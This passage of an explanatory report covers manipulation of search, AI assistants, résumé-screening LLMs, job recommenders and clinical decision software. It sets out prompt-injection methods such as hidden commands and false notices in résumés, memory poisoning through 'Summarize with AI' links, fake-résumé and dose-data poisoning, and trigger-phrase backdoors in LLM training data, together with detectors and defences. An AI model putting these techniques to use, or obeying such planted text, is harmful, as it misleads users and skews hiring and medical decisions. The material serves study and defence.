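Here r is the page's relevance to the query, a measures signs of search spam such as repeated words, and i measures how much the text resembles an instruction to an AI. The two products let a and i count differently on highly relevant pages, since a spammer has to make a page look relevant to get it retrieved. The filter learns b and the β weights from examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The filter removes pages that score above 0.974, and the next pages in the ranking take their places.

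The researchers tested the filter with 300 queries and four kinds of planted page, each carrying an instruction to the AI. The first kind repeated keywords in the title, the second hid them in metadata, and the third copied most of a genuine abstract. The fourth, doorway pages, opened with a summary written for one particular query. The ranking method BM25 put the planted page in the top ten in 1,129 of 1,200 cases without the filter and in 190 with it. The filter reduced the number of such cases by 83 to 84 per cent for all three ranking methods tested, with almost no loss of quality in ordinary search results. Doorway pages were the hardest to stop, and 21 to 23 per cent of them still got through.

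Combining the signals seems to have helped. A filter that used only signs of spam blocked about as many planted pages as the combined filter but badly damaged ordinary results, while one that looked only for instructions let 42 per cent of the planted pages through. The comparison is rough because the three filters removed different numbers of clean pages. The combined filter wrongly removed about 0.6 per cent of clean results, slightly more than its target of 0.5 per cent.

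These results don't show that SearchInject makes AI answers safer. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages and two small language models, the researchers could not confirm a single case in which a model followed the planted instruction, even without the filter, so there was no measurable harm for the filter to reduce. The test collection also lacked the links, publication dates and site reputations that a real search engine would use, and the attackers didn't adapt to the filter.

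The filter may also target the less effective kind of attack. Chen and colleagues found that hidden instructions almost never changed a recommendation, while plain false claims often did. A well-written article like Lasso's contains no instruction to detect and few signs of spam. Google's June 2026 spam update extended its policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, as Truelogic notes, but the company still has to recognise such pages to enforce them.

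### Planting a preference in an assistant's memory

In memory poisoning, someone plants a preference in an AI assistant's memory. The assistant treats the preference as the user's own, so the preference doesn't have to compete with other results each time the user asks a question, as a planted page does.

In February 2026 security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to bias AI assistants in their favour. A link to an AI assistant can include a prompt, which the assistant receives as if the user had typed it. The prompts in these links included a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. The most aggressive prompts included entire passages of marketing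 copy for the assistant to store.

The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. All the prompts came from real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were available, which helps explain why so many unrelated companies used similar wording.

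Whether the prompts worked depended on the assistant and changed as companies updated their products. Microsoft says that it has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Users can also check an assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, though few are likely to do so unless they suspect something.

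The investigation counted attempts and did not measure harm. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract after an assistant with a poisoned memory recommends the supplier. The researchers didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the request or how often a stored request changed a recommendation. The count came from email, so it would also have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Some companies may have seen the buttons as ordinary marketing, but users who clicked had asked only for a summary and got no notice that the button would also try to change the assistant's later advice.

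## Résumés written to manipulate hiring software

A job applicant, like the owner of a web page, writes text that software will score. The applicant doesn't have to get the document found, because the employer has asked for it. But a recruiter may open the same file, so an applicant who adds text to influence only the software has to hide it from human readers.

### From counting words to asking a model

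The simplest screening programs look for words the employer has listed. A program searching for "SQL" passes an applicant who writes "SQL" and rejects one who writes "database queries", so the obvious tactic is to copy words from the job advertisement.

Later programs compare whole documents. A common method, TF-IDF, gives each word a weight:

weight = appearances in the document × log(total documents / documents containing the word)

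Among 100 résumés, each mention of a skill has a weight of log 50 if two applicants list it and log 2 if 50 do, so the rarer skill counts 5.6 times as much. The program then measures the cosine similarity between the résumé's weights and the advertisement's, so an applicant gains most by using the advertisement's rarer terms.

Text embeddings, the vectors that neural search also uses to represent meaning, can match "database queries" with "SQL". *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings* (Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh, 2021) showed that applicants could exploit such matching too. In its "rank attack", a program deletes each word of the job advertisement in turn and checks how far the advertisement's vector moves. It takes the 50 words that matter most, tries adding each one to the applicant's résumé, and keeps those that make the résumé most similar to the advertisement. The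 researchers ran the attack on 100 computer science résumés and 50 advertisements, changing one résumé at a time.

The altered résumé rose 16 places on average when ranked with Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model. Adding ten words raised it 12 places and adding ten three-word phrases raised it 25, probably because the encoder takes word order into account. Adding more eventually stopped helping, as 20 two-word phrases raised it about 30 places and 50 raised it about 28. TF-IDF was easier to manipulate, with an average rise of about 25 places, and single words worked better there than phrases.

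Samadi and colleagues expected applicants to add only skills they had, but in their experiments they added the top-scoring words whether or not the applicant had those skills. An honest applicant would therefore gain less than the experiments showed. The attack also requires knowledge of the scoring method or the chance to make repeated trial submissions, and most applicants have neither.

Many employers now use an LLM to assess résumés, often after an older method has reduced the number of applicants. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes a process, informed by interviews with several companies, in which an embedding model retrieves the résumés closest to the job advertisement and an LLM then summarises them. A résumé may therefore have to pass through two kinds of software before a recruiter sees a summary of it.

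An LLM can recognise that two differently worded résumés describe equivalent careers, but it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Trivial factors, such as the order of the résumés, can also change its judgement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two chose it less than half the time if it came first. Someone who runs the software can control this order, but applicants can't.

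### What hidden text does to an LLM's verdict

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired 150 real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and asked LLMs to rate each applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added one of four kinds of hidden text: a command to approve the applicant, invented work experience, a list of keywords, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. The table shows how often applicants' ratings rose.

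| Model | Command | Invented experience | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |

The false notice was usually the most effective manipulation, and keywords were usually the least effective. The same model could be easy or fairly hard to fool, depending on how much reasoning it did before answering.

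Hidden text also helped plainly unsuitable candidates. Three human reviewers had unanimously rejected 19 of the pairings they examined. The models rejected 94.7 per cent of these without hidden text, but upgraded 42.2 per cent with it.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can also be manipulated. Roy and colleagues report that requests embedded in résumés succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no safeguards.

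### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They flagged 2,030, or about 1 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained hidden skills, experience or other job-related text, most often lists of skills, but no instruction to the software. About 140 résumés, roughly one in 1,400 of those searched, contained an instruction.

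Most of these applicants had therefore used a method similar to the weakest one Mu and colleagues tested. It may still be a sensible choice, because many systems sort a résumé into fields and apply keyword rules before an LLM evaluates it. Applicants also hid keywords in some résumés from 2019, before LLMs were used for screening.

In the older of the study's two data sets, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the other data set, which begins in July 2024, the share fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Only the estimated number of such résumés kept rising, because employers received more applications, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable rise over the past one to two years. Zhang and colleagues speculate that publicity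 about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of getting caught caused the fall.

The data did not include hiring decisions, so the study can't show whether the hidden text helped anyone.

### Two ways to find it

The detector behind these counts first uses fixed rules to find suspicious text, meaning text that is tiny, that nearly matches the colour of its background, or that leaves almost no visible marks on the displayed page. It then passes only those passages to an LLM, which classifies each one as deliberately hidden or not.

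A slower detector gives an image-reading model both the page as a person sees it and the text a machine extracts from the file. The model looks for words that are in the file but not visible on the page.

The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
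| Rules and LLM only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks they estimated each detector's precision, the share of flagged résumés that contained deliberately hidden text, at 86.1 per cent for rules and LLM and 92.7 per cent for page comparison. Per résumé, the rule-based detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent, while page comparison takes 25 seconds and costs more than a cent.

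The rule-based detector flagged 793 applicants with 86.1 per cent precision, so about 110 of them had done nothing wrong. Some had used decorative text or a template that left a faint watermark. Page comparison sometimes misclassified visible text as hidden.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent a conservative lower bound because the detectors may miss cases. But the 2,030 flagged résumés include false alarms, perhaps 280 if the precision was the same throughout. The 100 clean résumés are also too few to show that misses are rare. They are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would mean more than 1,800 further cases among the résumés that neither detector flagged.

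General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text. Such tools mostly look for commands, so they can miss a hidden list of skills, which reads like any other part of a résumé.

### Why the advantage fades as others copy it

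In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two LLMs to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added a sentence to one résumé, either praising the applicant or telling the model to rate the applicant above everyone else. Neither sentence mentioned a new qualification.

When all ten applicants had the same experience, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the altered résumé an average of 4.2 places higher when the alteration was praise and 4.1 places higher when it was the instruction. The average starting place among ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. GPT-4o mini moved the résumé up less, by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for the instruction.

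The gains shrank as more applicants used the text. Some of this is simple arithmetic, because every place that one applicant gains is a place that another loses. Suppose the text always lifts a résumé above those without it, and the order is otherwise random:

| Applicants using the text, out of 10 | Average change for users | Average change for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up 4.5 | down 0.5 |
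| 5 | up 2.5 | down 2.5 |
| 8 | up 1.0 | down 4.0 |
| 10 | none | – |

In this simplified case, the benefit of using the text doesn't shrink as more applicants use it. If five of the other nine applicants use it, the tenth can expect to finish eighth without it and between third and fourth with it. That is a gain of 4.5 places, the same as for the first user. Everyone may end up using the text, with nobody better off than at the start.

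On DeepSeek the advantage disappeared sooner than the table suggests. Once about 80 per cent of résumés contained the sentence, hardly any rose in the ranking because, Baxi and colleagues explain, it no longer set anyone apart. They didn't measure what happened to applicants who left it out, so the pressure on applicants to include it is inferred from the arithmetic.

A weaker applicant can overtake a stronger one if the text raises the model's rating of them by more than their weaker qualifications lower it. To test this, the researchers gave five applicants ten years of experience and the other five the job's minimum of five years. On GPT-4o mini, praise had no effect on the less experienced applicants' rankings. On DeepSeek, it raised their rankings in 41 per cent of trials, by an average of more than seven places in those trials.

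The instruction was more effective, raising the less experienced applicants by 2.6 places on GPT-4o mini and 6.5 on DeepSeek. If they would otherwise have filled the bottom five places, they started eighth on average, so a rise of 6.5 places took them past almost everyone. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates the instruction's effect on DeepSeek's rankings.

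Real applicant pools are larger and more varied than the experiment's, and recruiters compare more than years of experience. The experiment also used only one job and two fixed sentences. Its practical lesson is that applicants of similar quality are the easiest to reorder, and they often fall on either side of a cut-off.

### Separating the résumé from the instructions

A hidden instruction has its best chance when the software pastes the résumé straight after the employer's instructions, with nothing to show the LLM where one ends and the other begins. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, offers an open-source defence with four steps:

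1. Keep only the text that would be visible on the page.
2. Remove invisible characters and replace lookalike letters with ordinary ones.
3. Delete phrases that the program recognises as instructions.
4. Put what remains inside a marked block, and tell the LLM that everything in the block is information about the applicant and never an instruction.

The program also removes any copies of the block's markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't close the block early. Barach tested the defence on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an instruction. Half of the 72 used well-known wording, and the rest used paraphrases chosen to get past the filter. An attack counted as successful if it changed the screening result.

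| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting recognised instructions | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked block only | 0% |
| All four steps | 0% |

The zeros result from how Barach built the test. It used a simulated screener instead of a real LLM, and this screener follows recognised instructions outside the marked block and ignores everything inside it. Such a boundary only partly protects a real model, as Barach acknowledges. The test documents averaged 462 characters, much shorter than most résumés, and the program can't yet read PDFs.

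In tests on real models, Roy and colleagues found that clear permission rules and a separation between résumé text and instructions reduced the success of embedded requests from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent. They also found that an attack could leave the decision unchanged but distort the reasons the model gave for it, which could mislead a recruiter who reads them.

ResumeShield's detector found 68 of the 72 manipulated documents and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean ones. The four it missed all had the instruction in visible text. Software can flag hidden text whatever it says, because hiding it is suspicious in itself. An applicant who leaves the instruction visible to avoid this risks a recruiter reading it.

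The marked block does little against hidden lists of skills, the most common kind of manipulation. The LLM is instructed to treat everything in the block as information about the applicant, and it already treats hidden skills that way. Keeping only visible text removes both hidden skills and hidden instructions, so it matters more than the block in most of the cases that Zhang and colleagues found. No step can catch a false claim in visible text, which someone has to check against a reference or a certificate.

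Some defences make screening worse for honest people. When Mu and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject cheats, the attack success rate fell by 10.1 percentage points, but the share of honest applicants who passed also fell, from 46.2 to 33.7 per cent. Combining the warning with special training cut the attack success rate by 26.3 points, but only 26.8 per cent of honest applicants passed, about four in ten fewer than with no defence.

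### Fake careers on a job platform

Fake résumés can change what a job platform recommends to all its users, not just the result of one application, as hidden text does. *Fake Resume Attacks* (Yamashita, Tran and Lee, 2024) studied models that learn from users' careers to predict a person's next employer. Platforms use these predictions to recommend companies to job seekers, and job seekers to recruiters.

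One attack works like the shilling attacks on shops, but uses invented careers instead of invented ratings. A program called FRANCIS is trained on a substitute model and generates careers that make a chosen company appear in more people's recommendations. To keep the careers plausible, it links only companies that are close together in a network of real job changes.

The researchers measured success by dividing the target company's top-ten hit ratio after the attack by its ratio before. A result of 2 means twice as many people see the company. The table gives results for about 10,000 technology résumés and a prediction model designed at LinkedIn.

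| Fake résumés added | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 résumés) | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 1% | 4.98 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 23.17 | 3.36 |

Small companies were easier to promote because they appeared in few genuine career histories. Demotion was less effective, reducing small companies' visibility by 27 to 39 per cent and barely affecting large ones. The attack hardly changed the model's overall accuracy, which makes it harder to notice.

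Yamashita and colleagues report that in an additional test with about 20,000 résumés, two fake ones raised small companies' visibility by 14 per cent. This may be chance, because in the main experiments ten randomly generated careers meant to promote small companies lowered their visibility by 17 per cent. When at least 1 per cent of résumés were fake, the effects were far too large to dismiss as chance, but few attackers could control 1 per cent of the accounts on a large platform.

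The researchers also tried to match chosen job seekers with large companies. Adding 1 per cent fake résumés more than doubled the hit ratio for a random fifth of the technology users. Because the test promoted so many people at once, it doesn't show how well the method would work for a single applicant.

Fake professional profiles exist in large numbers. In 2022 LinkedIn had about 1,000 profiles of nonexistent SpaceX engineers, although there is no evidence that they altered anyone's recommendations. The victims of a successful attack would probably never know. A job seeker would see a worse list of employers, and a company might lose applicants to a rival. A recruiter could overlook a qualified person because someone else had taken their place on the shortlist.

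### Who is harmed, and the applicants' reply

A manipulated résumé can lead an employer to interview or hire someone less suitable, though the employer may notice at the interview. The applicant who would otherwise have had that interview gets no second chance and usually no explanation. Defences against manipulation also harm honest applicants, through false accusations and stricter screening.

Applicants can lose places to weaker candidates even when nobody cheats. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 LLMs write cover letters for the same candidates and asked nine of them to score the applications. In the worst combination, about 8% of strong candidates fell behind weaker ones only because a different model had written their letters. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop did worst, which puts people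 who can't pay for a better model at a disadvantage. Choosing a popular writing tool can affect a rival much as hidden text does, though it isn't manipulation by any reasonable definition.

Applicants can reply that opaque screening encourages such tactics. They seldom know which software an employer uses or what it looks for, and the employer's choice of model can matter more than anything they write. Mu and colleagues tested three LLMs on the same 463 pairings of applicants and jobs, with no hidden text. One model accepted 80.3 per cent and another 19.9 per cent, and all three produced the same decision in only 20.7 per cent of cases. Someone rejected by such software might reasonably see a hidden list of genuine skills as a way to be considered fairly.

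That is a good argument against the employer, though human screening isn't consistent either. The three reviewers in the same study agreed on only 20 of 61 pairings. It is a weaker defence of hidden text, because applicants who use it take places from others who face the same opaque system. Applicants with genuine skills can also list them where a recruiter can see them, so they have little honest reason to hide them. Employers could reduce the temptation by publishing what they screen for, but this would also tell dishonest applicants which skills to invent.

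## Tampering with clinical decision systems

Doctors use clinical decision support software much as recruiters use screening programs, to help judge one person at a time. The doctor still decides, but a skewed suggestion can harm the patient, who usually never sees it. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) cites research that put the software's use in primary care at between 71.8 and 100 per cent.

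### From a patient's record to a suggestion

NarxCare, sold by Bamboo Health, scores a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Its formula is proprietary, and according to a journal article quoted by Drug Policy Facts, such tools entered clinics without rigorous outside validation.

Other programs predict a dose from a weighted sum of details in the patient's record, like the sum behind a ranking score. The programs learn the weights from earlier patients. Researchers often use warfarin, a blood thinner, as a test case because too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. For warfarin, these details include the patient's age, other medicines and variants of two genes.

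The simplest programs are alerts. If a record meets certain conditions, a message appears, perhaps with a list of treatments to choose from.

Doctors expect clinical decision systems to be wrong sometimes. The warfarin models in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) miss the right weekly dose by about 8.5 milligrams on average, when a typical dose is about 30. If someone altered such a model to add 3 milligrams to every weekly dose it suggests, a doctor would have to compare suggested and final doses for about 100 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, assuming the ordinary errors follow a normal distribution. Few doctors keep such a tally, and any single bad suggestion might just mean that the patient is unusual.

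Blood tests show whether a warfarin dose was right, but no test shows whether a patient with moderate back pain should have had an opioid. A doctor who follows a skewed suggestion to prescribe one may therefore never find out that it was skewed.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

From July 2016 to spring 2019, Practice Fusion's records software showed doctors across the United States an alert designed to sell opioids. The San Francisco company gave doctors the software for free and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts. It admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that it had sold this alert to an opioid maker. The buyer is called "Pharma Co. X" in that document, but later charges identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

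The talks began in autumn 2013 with the idea of checking for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, which might have protected patients. The companies didn't pursue it. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at people who had never taken opioids and people on immediate-release opioids. Immediate-release opioids were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release products but less profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion's sales model predicted 2,777 extra patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Staff kept these figures out of the written proposal and planned to discuss them with Purdue in person.

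Purdue paid $959,700, split equally among the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*. Under the contract, the project had to follow evidence-based guidelines and could not encourage the use of any Purdue product. But Purdue's director of e-marketing, who was not a doctor, helped define chronic pain for the alert, helped choose its pain questionnaire and had to approve its logic.

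The software first asked the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. It suggested the longer questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. It then prompted the doctor to write a treatment plan from a menu of nine options if the patient had repeated scores of 4 or more, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire.

Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read it while designing the alert but didn't follow it. They took most of the treatment menu from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that was not meant as clinical instruction, and added opioids.

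| Part of the alert | What the companies chose | What the guidance advised |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who trigger the treatment prompt | Repeated scores of 4 or more, or chronic pain with a completed questionnaire | CDC: extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain |
| Opioids on the menu | Short-acting and extended-release together, even for people new to opioids | CDC: prefer other treatments, and start any opioid with an immediate-release one |
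| When to record a plan | Only above the pain threshold or for chronic pain | Federal quality measure: whenever an assessment finds pain |
| Checks for addiction risk | None | Journal article: screening questions, urine tests and prescription records |

The bias came from offering extended-release opioids to patients who had no clear need for them, and from raising the subject of pain so often. The order of the menu would not have revealed it, because the options were alphabetical and opioid therapy came sixth. Purdue's marketing staff expected the alert to keep doctors thinking about pain, and liked the idea of effectively being in the examination room.

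In April 2016 one of Purdue's doctors warned in writing that the alert "can increase ERO use", meaning the use of extended-release opioids. After the same doctor raised concerns again in June, Purdue dropped its plan to measure switches to those drugs but left the alert unchanged.

At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million patient visits and that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39 per cent of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared, although those patients may have had worse pain to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The material Practice Fusion supplied for the legal review left out the commercial aim.

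At a public symposium, the companies later presented a poster showing that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 per cent. But doctors who received the alert were also recording thousands of extra plans a month, so a smaller share didn't necessarily mean fewer opioids. The poster gave no figures for prescriptions and didn't disclose the marketing department's role.

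Doctors had little reason to suspect any of this. For *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), the Los Angeles Times interviewed a dermatologist who had used the software for five years and couldn't recall seeing such an alert.

### Admissions, allegations and penalties

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for taking kickbacks from the opioid maker, which the company admitted doing. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Those claims remain allegations, except for the conduct that Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case. The government alleged that thirteen other sponsored alerts were intended to raise drug sales, and that some sponsors had drafted the wording.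 It also alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained federal certification by misrepresenting what its software could do.

Practice Fusion removed all its sponsored alerts, according to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, and an independent body must now approve any new one. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct predated the purchase, but the alert kept running until spring 2019.

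Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, one of them for the alert. Its chairman, Robert S. Miller, admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

The case ended on 28 April 2026, when a federal court imposed a fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. These penalties punish Purdue for the alert and also for misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration and marketing opioids to doctors it had good reason to think were prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose. The government will credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for value that the bankruptcy passes to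 state, local and tribal governments.

Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May, according to the company's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026). Knoa Pharma, a new public benefit company, is replacing Purdue, which has closed, according to HMP Global's *Purdue Pharma Shutdown Marks New Chapter in the Opioid Epidemic Response* (2026). The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, will pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*.

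### What happened to prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. In the case against Purdue, prosecutors inferred from this difference that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because doctors who treat many patients for pain would both trigger more alerts and prescribe more opioids.

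Li and Zhou instead compared changes over time among 57,138 doctors, 5,401 of whom had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed. The table shows the average number of Medicare claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, which include Purdue's products. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

| Period | Practice Fusion doctors | Other doctors |
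|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert running | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed fewer opioids as rules tightened, but doctors using Practice Fusion cut back less. Their average fell by 2.5 claims while the alert was running, compared with 3.6 for the others. After adjusting for differences between doctors, regions and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert raised claims by 5.9 per cent, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. Doctors who checked their own figures would probably have seen a fall and had no reason to worry.

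An extra 0.8 claims per doctor per year comes to about 13,000 for 5,401 doctors over three years. The alert reached 97,000 health workers in its first five months, and many of their patients weren't on Medicare, so the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands of extra prescriptions is plausible. The alert appeared 230 million times, so even 50,000 extra prescriptions would be one for every 4,600 appearances.

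The gap between the two groups widened to 11.6 per cent after Practice Fusion removed the alert. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit. The gap was similar among doctors who had moved or changed employers and so had new patients, which suggests that addicted patients returning to the same doctors don't explain it. The gap was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, but state limits on opioid prescribing made little difference.

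The study identifies doctors by the software they adopted, not by whether they saw or used the alert. The gap could also have widened if practices that chose free software were slower to respond to national pressure against opioids. But the two groups followed similar trends before the alert, and Li and Zhou found no significant difference in short-acting opioid claims while it ran. The alert is therefore the more likely cause, at least until 2018.

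### Poisoned records and warfarin doses

Practice Fusion and Purdue skewed hand-written rules. If a model instead learns from patients' records, someone can skew its suggestions by supplying false records, without access to the software. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which no patient received a dose based on a skewed suggestion.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues used a public data set of 5,700 warfarin patients. They generated false records with the same kind of two-level optimisation that researchers use against recommender systems, then trained linear models on the real and false records together. At a poisoning ratio of 20 per cent, the doses suggested by LASSO, a common method, changed by at least 139 per cent for half the patients. At 8 per cent, the suggested doses still changed by about 75 per cent or more for half the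 patients.

Changes this large are dangerous but easy to notice. The unpoisoned models suggested between 21 and 42 milligrams a week for half the patients, so a doctor would probably question a suggestion of 72. Also, few attackers could supply a fifth of the records.

Müller and colleagues added 2 per cent false records to the warfarin data, an amount that one participant could supply, since the 59 contributors provided 1.7 per cent each on average. Each false record described a realistic patient whose true dose was near one end of the permitted range, but gave a dose at the other end. The attacker needs some similar data but doesn't have to know what kind of model is trained on the false records. In the table, average errors are in milligrams a week, and a dose is acceptable if it is within 20 per cent of the right one.

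| Model | Error, clean data | Error, poisoned data | Change in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | −22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |

Huber regression hardly changed because it limits the influence of records that are far from the model's prediction, but it did badly against some of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks. Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model to the records it predicts best, which kept errors within 1 per cent of a clean model's. But Müller and colleagues point out that TRIM's user has to guess how many records are false. Guessing too low leaves some false records in, and guessing too high removes genuine ones. In medicine, the genuine records that fit worst may belong to unusual patients, whose doses are already the hardest to predict.

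A hospital that tested the poisoned LASSO model on trusted records would find that the average error had risen from about 8.5 to 11 milligrams. The test would expose the attack because it made doses worse for patients in general. If an attacker instead added an error of 10 milligrams for a group that made up 2 per cent of patients, the average would rise by at most 0.2 milligrams. Jagielski and colleagues describe targeted attacks of this kind but didn't test them.

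### Whether the share or the number of false documents matters

LLMs learn much of their medical knowledge from the public web, where anyone can plant false text. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with misinformation about vaccines, using about 2,000 machine-written articles. The model became more likely to produce harmful medical claims, but poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers estimated that poisoning the same share of a training set 20 times larger would take 40,000 articles.

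That estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of false text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for backdoors it depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as is normal. The researchers poisoned each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

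With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B. The success of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. A hospital that adapts an existing model with data from outside contractors could face the same risk, though there is less research on how easily an attacker could get into such data. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

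Both findings may be right, because the attacks differ. Clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them does little to contradict the planted ones. The same was true of the rare mark in Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiment. Accurate writing about vaccines can contradict false claims about them, and a larger training set usually contains more of it, so the share of planted documents probably matters more in that attack. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

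For a simple dose model, the effect of false records depends on their share of the data. If 2 per cent of records give doses that are 60 milligrams too high, the average dose in the data rises by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 milligrams, whatever the size of the data set. To cause that rise, an attacker needs 114 false records in a data set of 5,700, but 11,400 in one of 570,000. Pooling data from many hospitals therefore offers some protection to a dose model, but may offer little against a backdoor in an LLM.

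Ordinary benchmarks would usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. A doctor would notice gibberish, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether 250 documents could make a model do something subtler, such as favour one drug when a certain phrase appears in a patient's notes. Someone who wants to promote a treatment through AI answers can also publish a website more easily than they can poison training data. Lasso's website about colloidal silver influenced models as soon as they read it, without any retraining.

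## Changes to the weights, settings and prompts of a system

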